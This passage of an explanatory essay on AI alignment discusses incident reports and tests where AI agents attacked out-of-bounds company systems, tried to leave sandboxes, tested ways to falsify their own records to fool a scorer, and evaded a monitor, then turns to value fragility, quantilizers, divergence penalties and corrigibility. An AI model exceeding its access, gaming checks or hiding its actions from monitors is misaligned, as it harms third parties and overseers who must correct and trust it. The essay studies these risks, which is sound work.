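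Opus 4.7 is a better example of a slight fault with large consequences. It recognised that the company was real but almost never asked whether it had permission to attack. In replays from that transcript, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A model that respects limits when it sees them, but seldom checks for them, may cause no trouble in a closed exercise.

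In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tests of a method for doing this. They seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. It is hard to call this a small misalignment, even though the goal of passing a test was ordinary.

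Mythos 5's misalignment looks larger or smaller depending on which situations are sampled. The model used the excuse about simulated websites in 0.025% of training episodes. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The two figures measure different behaviour, and the second is probably too high because an automated tester was trying to provoke the model. But a developer who had seen only the first figure would have had little reason to expect the second. Anthropic admits that it saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release.

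Together, the incidents support the claim that wider access makes existing faults more harmful, but they are weaker evidence that the faults were small. In both companies' cases, the worst behaviour came from a tendency that was rare in most situations but common in a few that nobody had tested.

### Whether more capable models lapse less

Lapses might also become harder to prevent as systems become more capable. Misalignment is already hard to detect, predict and fix, and it occurs in very different systems, from chatbots that confidently state falsehoods to game-playing programs that collect points without finishing the game. If these difficulties grow with capability, more capable systems will be both harder to align and more harmful when misaligned, so two terms in the formula will rise together.

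One reason to expect the opposite is that misalignment usually makes a system less useful, which gives developers a commercial motive to reduce it. The results from Anthropic's simulated tests don't fit either pattern neatly. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved, ordered from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox in other coding work |
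|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as highly capable, tried to leave the sandbox much less often. In the security exercise, the newest models did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates. The newest models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

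The differences probably come more from training than from capability. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks meant to teach it proper limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other didn't, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake. In this case the commercial motive worked against alignment. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these kinds of practice tasks showed clearly less biased reasoning than the released model.

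How long a system works without interruption also affects how often it lapses. Mythos 5 stopped before a harmful step 90% of the time when researchers had just reminded it which systems were in bounds, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder. An instruction that is enough for a short task may therefore be too weak for one that lasts 30 hours.

How much harm a lapse does depends partly on how soon someone notices it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

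Other safeguards reduce the lapse rate directly. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of the rate in its bare test set-up. By the formula, a cut that large would offset a hundredfold increase in actions or in harm per lapse, if it also held in the rare situations where lapses do the most damage.

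## How far similar values diverge under strong optimisation

Almost anyone would consider an attack on an unrelated company a failure. It is harder to judge a system that avoids such failures, somehow comes to control the future, and optimises it for values that are nearly right. If *value fragility* is true, such a future would be worth little by the right values. Much of the field's pessimism is based on this idea, because it would leave the designers of a very powerful system almost no room for error.

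### Minds with one value missing

In his essay on the subject, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values. One is the mind from the first section that never tires of repeating a single experience. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. A third places no value on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

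Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not make a maximiser get bored, because it has reason to try new things only until further searching stops being useful. After that, it does best to repeat the best thing it has found. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and an AI without that desire would not see repetition as a mistake to correct.

The same reasoning applies to other values. Good things come about because somebody values them and acts to produce them, so a future that nobody steers towards human values won't be optimised for those values. The stronger conclusion that such a future would be worth almost nothing needs another premise, usually that the things people value take matter and energy, which most other goals would use differently.

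### Grace's objection

Carlsmith mentions a reply by Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI. She points out that the examples of boredom, contact with reality and consciousness are a special case of "slightly different" values, because each leaves out one value completely and gets the rest exactly right. A system that learned values from evidence might instead get many of them a little wrong. Leaving a value out can do far more harm than giving it too little weight, as Neth's example of happiness and beauty illustrates.

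Yudkowsky has also made the broader claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for a description written like a computer program, where one wrong character can change the whole meaning. It is less obvious for a concept a system has learned from millions of examples, because small changes to it often have small effects.

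Grace compares values with faces, which are also complicated. Anyone who tried to define a face in words would probably describe something monstrous. Yet image models that learn from photographs produce convincing faces, and their small errors tend to make a face slightly odd rather than worthless.

The comparison is good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts. It is weaker evidence about optimisation, because an image model is trained to produce typical faces. The argument for fragility concerns searches for the highest-scoring option, and a search for the picture that scores highest on a face recogniser can find patterns that no person would take for a face. Answering that argument would require a learned concept that stayed accurate for the highest-scoring options as well as the typical ones.

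### What "slightly" means

Whether V is fragile depends on how we measure the difference between U and V. When the railway junction had many switches, the faulty objective was almost identical to V when judged by the share of settings it got wrong, but very far from V when judged by its largest error.

The measure of similarity that seems natural to people may also be wrong for a system. A program that compares camera images may represent a sleeping patient and a dead one as nearly the same, although the difference matters greatly to people. Likewise, two objectives that people would describe in almost the same words can lead a system to very different outcomes.

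Fragility is how much worse the outcome gets, measured by V, when one ingredient, such as the objective, changes. This also depends on whether a single system maximises the objective without limit, whether it optimises only mildly, and whether people can keep correcting it. Two people can agree exactly on how far U is from V and still disagree about fragility, because one expects a sudden takeover by a maximiser and the other expects many imperfect systems that people gradually improve.

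One way to keep these questions apart is to choose a measure of distance that fits the scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the distance between two outcomes should depend on how similar they are in the AI's own concepts. In an economy of competing AI companies, it may depend on how much profit each one earns. A factory beside a clean river and one beside a poisoned river could then count as close, if they earn the same profit.

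### Errors that matter and errors that don't

A simple model shows why some errors are much cheaper than others. Near the best possible world, V is like the top of a hill, and it falls away faster in some directions than in others. Let x be how far the world is from ideal in something that hardly matters, such as the style of its buildings, and let y be how far it is from ideal in something that matters a lot, such as how much control people have over their own lives. Suppose that

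V = 100 − 0.01x² − y².

Shifting x by 10 units lowers a world's value by 1 point, while shifting y by the same amount lowers it by 100 points, which is the entire value of the best world.

Now suppose that the system's objective puts the top of the hill in the wrong place, at x = 10 and y = 10:

U = −(x − 10)² − (y − 10)².

The world starts at x = 0 and y = 0. The system can change x freely, and the table shows what happens as it gains the ability to change y.

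| Furthest it can move y | Where it ends up | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 99 |
| 2 | (10, 2) | 95 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 74 |
| 10 | (10, 10) | −1 |

U is the same in every row. While the system can change only the style of the buildings, its mistaken objective causes almost no loss, and the designers might reasonably conclude that V is robust.

An objective can also have its peak in the right place but slope away from it at the wrong rates. Suppose U swaps the two weights, so that U = 100 − x² − 0.01y². A system that can reach the peak does no harm, so abundant resources can hide the error. But if resources are scarce and x and y have to add up to 10, the best choice takes nearly all of the loss from the buildings, which keeps V at 99. The system takes nearly all of it from people's control over their lives, which leaves V at 2.

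The hill approximates V well only near the top. A system that optimises hard for a wrong objective may end up far from the top, where the slopes measured near it are little help in predicting V.

### The same argument between people

The general argument for fragility starts with two sets of values that differ slightly and concludes that strong optimisation drives them apart. Nothing in it is specific to machines, so Carlsmith tests it on people, whose values also differ slightly.

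He has friends who would happily repeat the best experience forever, or live in a simulation that felt perfect. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends' ideal futures would have lost nearly everything of value. That seems to put them in the same category as a *paperclip maximiser*, the standard example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Utilitarians can also diverge this way. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may read the same blogs and give to the same charities as negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life to prevent suffering.

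Carlsmith finds a similar pattern in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moral theories lead to the same conclusions about everyday cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor, partly because people built the theories to fit those cases. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism taken to extremes would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would mean spending all one's time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

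*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, explains why present agreement is weak evidence that people will agree later. People with different ideas of a good life all want better health because health helps with nearly everything. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they still have to choose between the things they wanted health for. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become a featureless state of bliss with hardly any wishes left to satisfy, so someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants would find little value in it.

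The essay compares moral reflection to walking. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles.

The usual explanations of how an AI's values could go wrong apply to people too. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first advanced AI systems to be a tangle of conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on how each system happens to resolve the conflicts. People have conflicting drives too. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual values, so an AI that reflects on what it wants could go in almost any direction. Carlsmith asks what stops this from happening to people. People's values start out closer to one another's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown how close they must be to stay similar.

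Carlsmith thinks the simple argument is missing something, because taking it further leads to an absurd result. If small differences in values are disastrous, people can't trust even their own future selves, whose values might shift after a book, a love affair or something as minor as indigestion. Each person could then trust only their present self to control the future. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would, and whatever protects people from one another might also apply to some AI systems.

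### Convergence, acceptance or a false premise

One reply is that people's values only look different. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, and people who knew more and had longer to think might come to want the same things. This would distinguish people from AI systems, which start with different values. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended.

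Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that people's values would converge on reflection. If there are objective moral facts, they might be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after a thousand years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but few would cancel the present because of this. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same values. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experience is best and what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently.

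The record of moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. Many countries have moved towards similar liberal values, but this may reflect economic conditions, pressure from powerful states or the luck of who won certain wars. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but this is weak evidence of what they would have concluded through free reflection.

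Whether people's values would converge is also a separate question from whether those values are fragile. People might all end up with the same values even though any slight change to them would be disastrous, or they might end up with different values and still be delighted with one another's ideal futures.

Another response is to accept that people would be disasters for one another if any of them could optimise the universe, and to conclude that nobody should have that much power. This is more reasonable than it sounds, since power might also corrupt someone who tried to use it well. But the argument for fragility has little bearing on ordinary life, where nobody has that much power. If other people's values were a serious threat there, every birth would be bad news for everyone already alive. In fact, a larger population brings more inventions and more people to trade with.

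The remaining response is to reject the premise that slightly different values generally diverge under strong optimisation. Only some do, and we can say something about which ones.

### Values that stay compatible

Sets of values conflict less when one of them takes few resources to satisfy. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" conflicts with every other use of matter, while "make at least one paperclip" conflicts with almost nothing. In economists' terms, the first has *linear* returns, because twice the resources are worth twice as much, and the second is *satiable*, because resources beyond a certain point add nothing. Forethought gives an example on a larger scale. Suppose that most people want a happy, free society and a minority wants as much total happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy, and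 both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Human values are probably a mixture of wants that run out and wants that don't. A person can eat only so much, which suggests that selfish wants run out and leave very rich people with more to spend on others. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires so far give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants may never run out, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

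Some concern for what others want can also prevent disaster, and a small amount may be enough. Suppose that a system divides the universe's resources between its own projects and people. Let r be the share it leaves to people, let V run from 0 to 1, and let

U = (1 − r) + 0.01V.

The system gives people's values a hundredth of the weight it gives its own projects. If those values are satiable, so that a tiny share r of the universe nearly satisfies them, with V = 1 − e^(−1,000,000r), the system maximises U by leaving people about nine millionths of the universe. That gives them 99.99% of the value they could have had. But if V is linear, so that V = r, the system leaves them nothing.

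The system also has to be right about what people want. If it pursues a mistaken idea of their wishes, it is again optimising a slightly wrong objective. A system that asks people what they want, and accepts the answer, depends less on its first guess.

People who care mainly about avoiding bad things have less to fear from divergence. Someone whose only concern is to prevent suffering can accept a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, since none of them suffer. Most ways of arranging matter involve no suffering, so an AI can pursue a badly wrong objective and still produce an outcome that this person accepts. This offers little reassurance to people who also want good things to exist.

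Values can include rules about how to act. A system that refuses to deceive people or take what isn't its own can't reach every future that scores well on its goals. If its idea of honesty is slightly off, it will probably still behave much like an honest system in most situations. It isn't clear how much optimisation it would take for the two to behave very differently. The paperclip maximiser is a misleading example here because its values were never close to anybody's. But rules can diverge too. Alexander's list includes a morality of strict rules, which he thinks would oblige everyone to become a libertarian if taken far enough.

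### Whether many competing agents help

Many people feel that a future with a balance of power would be safer than one under a single ruler, even if nobody in it shared their exact values. It is less clear why. Suppose a hundred AI systems divide the universe equally, and each fills its share with a different kind of office equipment. The result is more varied than a universe of paperclips, but no better for anyone who wants people to flourish. If the systems instead negotiate a joint plan, they may act like a single system with a blended objective, which could also be slightly wrong.

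A balance of power helps if somebody with the right values has a share of it, and in the best case a small share is enough. Forethought compares this to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could acquire most of the coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Similarly, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well.

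Two groups can also gain by finding a use of resources that suits them both. Suppose one group values only bliss, the other values only wisdom, and each controls half the resources. Each gets half of what it could have had with all the resources if it uses its share separately. But if they can work together to create beings that are both nearly as blissful and nearly as wise as possible, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

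Such bargains are hardest when both groups have linear values and very particular ideas about what is best, because a compromise is then unlikely to be worth much to either. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Trade also creates a risk of extortion. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover pays. If such threats are common and people sometimes carry them out, a future with many powers could be worse than one with few. Forethought considers this problem important but says it hasn't studied it in depth.

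### Losing most of the value without a disaster

A system with slightly wrong values might produce a future that is pleasant but far below what was possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that this could happen even if nothing visibly goes wrong.

The essay measures the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best future people could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two, and any future worth more than 0.5 counts as "mostly great". The scale is so demanding that a future could be better than the present in every way and still score 0.01.

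Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live happy, free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They then list ways in which even this world might be missing most of what matters:

- It may own digital minds as property and give them far worse lives than they could have had.
- It may pursue the wrong idea of wellbeing, for example by filling space with machines that feel bliss but do nothing, or by failing to build them when bliss is all that counts.
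- It may be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better.
- It may forbid the best experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

The people living there might not notice any of these flaws, because people who don't exist can't complain about not existing, and designers could make digital servants who enjoy their work.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) models the value of the future as several factors multiplied together, so one flaw can greatly reduce the total. Someone with good friends, a good job and severe chronic pain has a life much less than two-thirds as good as it could be, and the future may be similar. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48.

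The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how likely a random future is to be at least half as good as the best realistic future, which is set at that 99.9% level. It also gives this probability for two variations.

| How the five factors combine | Chance of a future at least half as good as the best |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 1.6% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 13% |
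| Averaged, independent | 69% |

The second row represents a civilisation whose wisdom affects everything it does, so it gets all five factors right or wrong together. The third represents values in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. MacAskill's examples make it plausible that the factors multiply for some values, but they don't establish this for the future as a whole.

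Forethought also argues from the structure of moral views. If value is linear in resources, most futures fall short because they use too few of the resources available. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society that uses every galaxy could still fall far short, because the best use of a galaxy may be many times better than a good one.

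Most views on which value has an upper limit are also demanding, though they seem more forgiving. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations, people can affect only a tiny part of the total, and within that small range value is practically linear.

If the limit applies only to the difference people make, much depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose goods and bads have separate limits of the same size, and one star system of happy people gets halfway to the limit on goods. By symmetry, one star system of misery gets halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation that spread over 10²² stars and created misery around one of them would then lose half the value it had achieved.

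The forgiving views subtract bads from goods first and apply the limit afterwards. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views also have strange consequences. On these views, a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy galaxies elsewhere, would have zero total value, and adding one utopia around a single star would make the whole mostly great.

A critic can use Moorhouse and MacAskill's own method to argue against their conclusion. By their definition, if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, then a 60% chance of the best future with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be better. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as it gets. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the implication seems bizarre, but they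 find the alternatives even less plausible. They add that judging a gamble better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, since it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. If enough people aim for the best future, or trade with those who do, they may reach it. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1% of the best it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he now estimates 5% to 10%.

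## Limiting optimisation and keeping correction possible

A slightly wrong objective does little harm if the system never optimises it very hard, or if people can correct it before the damage is done. Designers have some control over both conditions.

### Choosing from the top few per cent

A maximiser takes whatever option scores highest on U, even if ordinary behaviour would almost never produce it. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less greedy rule, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works like this:

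1. Start with a baseline policy, such as a model of what a person would do in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions it might take by their expected U.
3. Keep the top fraction q, counting each action by how likely the baseline is to take it.
4. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative odds as under the baseline.

At q = 1, the system imitates the baseline. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the baseline might take.

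A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the baseline's actions, which makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If the baseline is a person who would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten thousand. The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous, so the bound also covers harms that nobody thought of.

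In the earlier example, U overrated the worst ten-thousandth of the options by 10, and a maximiser with a million options ended up with a V of −3.7. Here is how a quantilizer does in the same example if its baseline picks options at random.

| q | Average U | Average V | Chance of an overrated option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1% |
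| 0.003 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 10% |
| 0.0003 | 4.54 | 1.21 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 6.04 | −3.96 | 100% |

The number of options doesn't affect these figures as long as the mix stays the same. New options make a quantilizer more dangerous only if the baseline starts to use them. But U rises in every row, so designers who can see only U have no reason to stop lowering q. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

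Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since a harmful answer is at most n times as likely to reach the user as it would be with a single answer.

According to a comment on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers*, the important part of Taylor's work is a theorem, not the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers of language models already use. The theorem shows that no rule offers a better guarantee than quantilizing when designers know a safe policy but know nothing about where the harm lies. *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a rule makes some action far more likely than the safe policy does, all the hidden harm might be in that action. Among the rules that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the safe policy does, quantilizing achieves the highest U.

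### Where quantilizers fail

The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If ordinary behaviour causes a serious accident one time in a hundred, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100%, which rules out nothing. The guarantee also assumes that U omits only harms. If some ordinary actions do enormous good that U doesn't measure, selecting on U could exclude them, and only plain imitation is sure to keep them.

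Repeated choices are a bigger problem for AI agents. Suppose a person would take each step of a ten-step harmful plan with 10% probability, and so complete the plan one time in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take every step with certainty. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but the quantilizer then gets only one tenfold selection for all ten steps, instead of one at each step.

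A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI responds that a quantilizer won't do this if delegating to a maximiser would be very unusual under its baseline. This protects people only where building powerful optimisers is unusual, which it isn't at an AI company. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

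The bound applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person would come up with a cure for some disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will produce it at most one time in ten million. Quantilizers suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the intuition behind all such limits, that a system needs more optimisation pressure to discover reward hacking than to discover the behaviour people want. That is often true, but o3 needed fewer steps to copy the grading data than to solve its task honestly. Weaker optimisation doesn't help much if the system finds the shortcut first.

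### Goldilocks' Law

Developers more often limit optimisation by penalising a system for moving away from a baseline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which argues that a safe objective takes an enormous amount of information to specify, also proves a hopeful result about such penalties. In its model, the system chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected U) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

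P₀ is the baseline, which picks at random among the best policies that use no information about the environment or V. KL is the divergence from that baseline, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. Goldilocks' Law states that, however few bits the designers can convey about V, some U within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives a better expected result than the baseline. The law requires only that the baseline policies might really differ in value.

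The best P follows the exponential rule from the first section, with λ in place of k. At very low pressure, V rises if U and V are positively correlated across the baseline's choices, even weakly. Conveying a weak correlation takes very little information.

The railway junction, where the collision scores highest on U, shows how much depends on the baseline. The table gives the average V for three baselines that cause collisions at different rates and are otherwise equally likely to choose any safe setting.

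| λ | Collisions 1 in 4 | Collisions 1 in 100 | Collisions 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 50 | <0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 100 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.84 |
| 150 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.08 |

With the worst baseline, any pressure lowers V. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable U exists. With the best baseline, V stays high over a wide range of λ, but the average doesn't fully reflect the risk of collisions, which has risen from one in a million to about one in 2,200 at λ = 50.

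The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the right λ, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny. The paper suggests early stopping as another way to limit optimisation, by restricting how long a system can learn from its environment, but notes that any such limit reduces the value the system can produce.

### Which distance to penalise

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how strong a penalty needs to be. They assume only that U and V have some positive correlation r across the situations and actions that arise under the baseline policy. Elsewhere, U can be wrong by any amount. They then prove that, for any policy that does nothing the baseline would never do,

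(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are improvements over the baseline, and the σs are standard deviations under the baseline. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline. It equals the probability of each combination of situation and action under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline, averaged over what the new policy does, minus one.

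For a single choice by a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. In the quantilizer table, r is 0.995. At q = 0.01, the formula gives a lower bound of 1.7 on V, and the true value is 2.60. At q = 0.001, the bound falls to 0.5, although the true V is slightly higher than at q = 0.01. Designers who rely on the bound would therefore stop lowering q early, which is sensible if they can't measure V.

One change the theorem suggests is to penalise χ² divergence instead of KL divergence, which chatbot developers usually penalise. KL divergence grows slowly when a system does something the baseline almost never does. Suppose the baseline writes a certain nonsense text one time in a billion and the trained model writes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but χ² is about 100,000. Penalising χ² therefore largely closes the loophole in KL penalties that Kwa and colleagues found, where very rare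 outputs receive enormous rewards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a limit on χ² also limits the gain in U, provided that U has a finite variance under the baseline.

The other change is to compare the situations a system ends up in as well as the actions it takes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the diabetes simulation, V is the patient's health and U prioritises a low insulin bill. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the baseline, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. To measure this drift, the researchers trained a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the baseline's, and lowered the reward wherever the two were easy to tell apart.

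They tested the penalties in five settings, including the traffic and COVID simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In the tomato setting, a robot can raise U by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered to it. The table shows V (higher is better), with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL, actions only | χ², situations and actions | Trained on V |
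|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Optimising U without a penalty left V far below the baseline in every setting, while adding the χ² penalty raised V above the baseline in all of them. In traffic and diabetes, the gain was about 85% of what training on V itself would have achieved, but in the COVID simulation it was only about 11%.

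These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew V. They found that χ² penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to a designer who has to guess the strength. For a chatbot that writes one reply, comparing situations adds nothing to comparing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but they didn't test such agents.

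Designers can also limit how far ahead a system optimises. An agent that writes tests and then code can pass easily by writing weak tests first. If developers reward each step only by whether a supervisor approves of it, not by what happens later, the agent gains nothing from making the later steps easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a 2025 result in which this method avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including on a task like this one. It warns that a naive version could produce agents that can't make the long-term plans that many uses require.

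### Updating the objective in time

The other way to keep small errors small is to fix them as they appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this in the same model, where optimising an incomplete objective drives everything the objective omits to its minimum.

The first proposal is a low-impact rule under which the system must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. If the designers set U equal to V with those attributes held at their present values, any gain in U is an equal gain in V. But the rule can prevent the system from doing anything useful. In the recommendation example, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the squares of these values already add up to the limit of 100. Because the system can't reduce diversity or well-being, it can't raise ad revenue or engagement quality either, so V stays at 16 although 20 was possible.

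The rule is also hard to apply, because designers would have to protect a long list of things they haven't identified. Some researchers instead limit how much the system changes the world overall. Taylor suggests requiring low impact only within a chosen domain. This would give up less, but only the quantilizer's general bound would apply outside that domain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let people look at the world at regular intervals and either change U or switch the system off. In the worst case this still fails, because the system might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in U before anyone looks. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it takes resources from omitted attributes only when it spends them on attributes in U.

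Under that assumption, people can ensure that the first steps always help by including in U the attributes that add the most to V per unit of resources at that moment. In the recommendation example, these are ad revenue and engagement quality, because they start low. Raising them helps until all four attributes reach 5, when people should switch the system off.

Suppose the system raises revenue and quality by one unit each per week. V is highest after four weeks and is back where it started after six. People who check every week will stop the system at the right time. A system with the same objective that works ten times as fast will pass the best point and reach the bad final state in just over four days, before the first check. The theorem therefore requires the system to change the world slowly compared with how often people can respond, and it also requires the system not to interfere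 when they do.

Combining the two methods works best. At each check, people put the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources into U, and the system keeps the others unchanged. In the example, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises V from 16 to 18, and then trade well-being for engagement quality, which raises V to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this process always reaches the best possible state.

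For this to work, people need to know how much each attribute is worth at the margin. In the second round, U also has to include well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure. Updating lets people deal with a few attributes at a time, but in this example they have to include each of the four at some point.

### Whether small errors shrink

In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system that accepts correction will also help to remove its remaining errors. A system usually prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it would pass on the distortion. But a *corrigible* system, which helps people correct it, prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even though its own don't match them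 perfectly, because it can predict that the overseer would want the match to improve.

Christiano compares this to a *basin of attraction*. A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls towards the bottom, and designers likewise only have to get the system somewhere inside the basin. Suppose a system starts with ten faults. With the system's help, people remove 30% of the existing faults in each new version, which also adds one. After ten versions, about 3.5 faults remain. If the system hides its faults and people remove none, it has 20 after the same number of versions.

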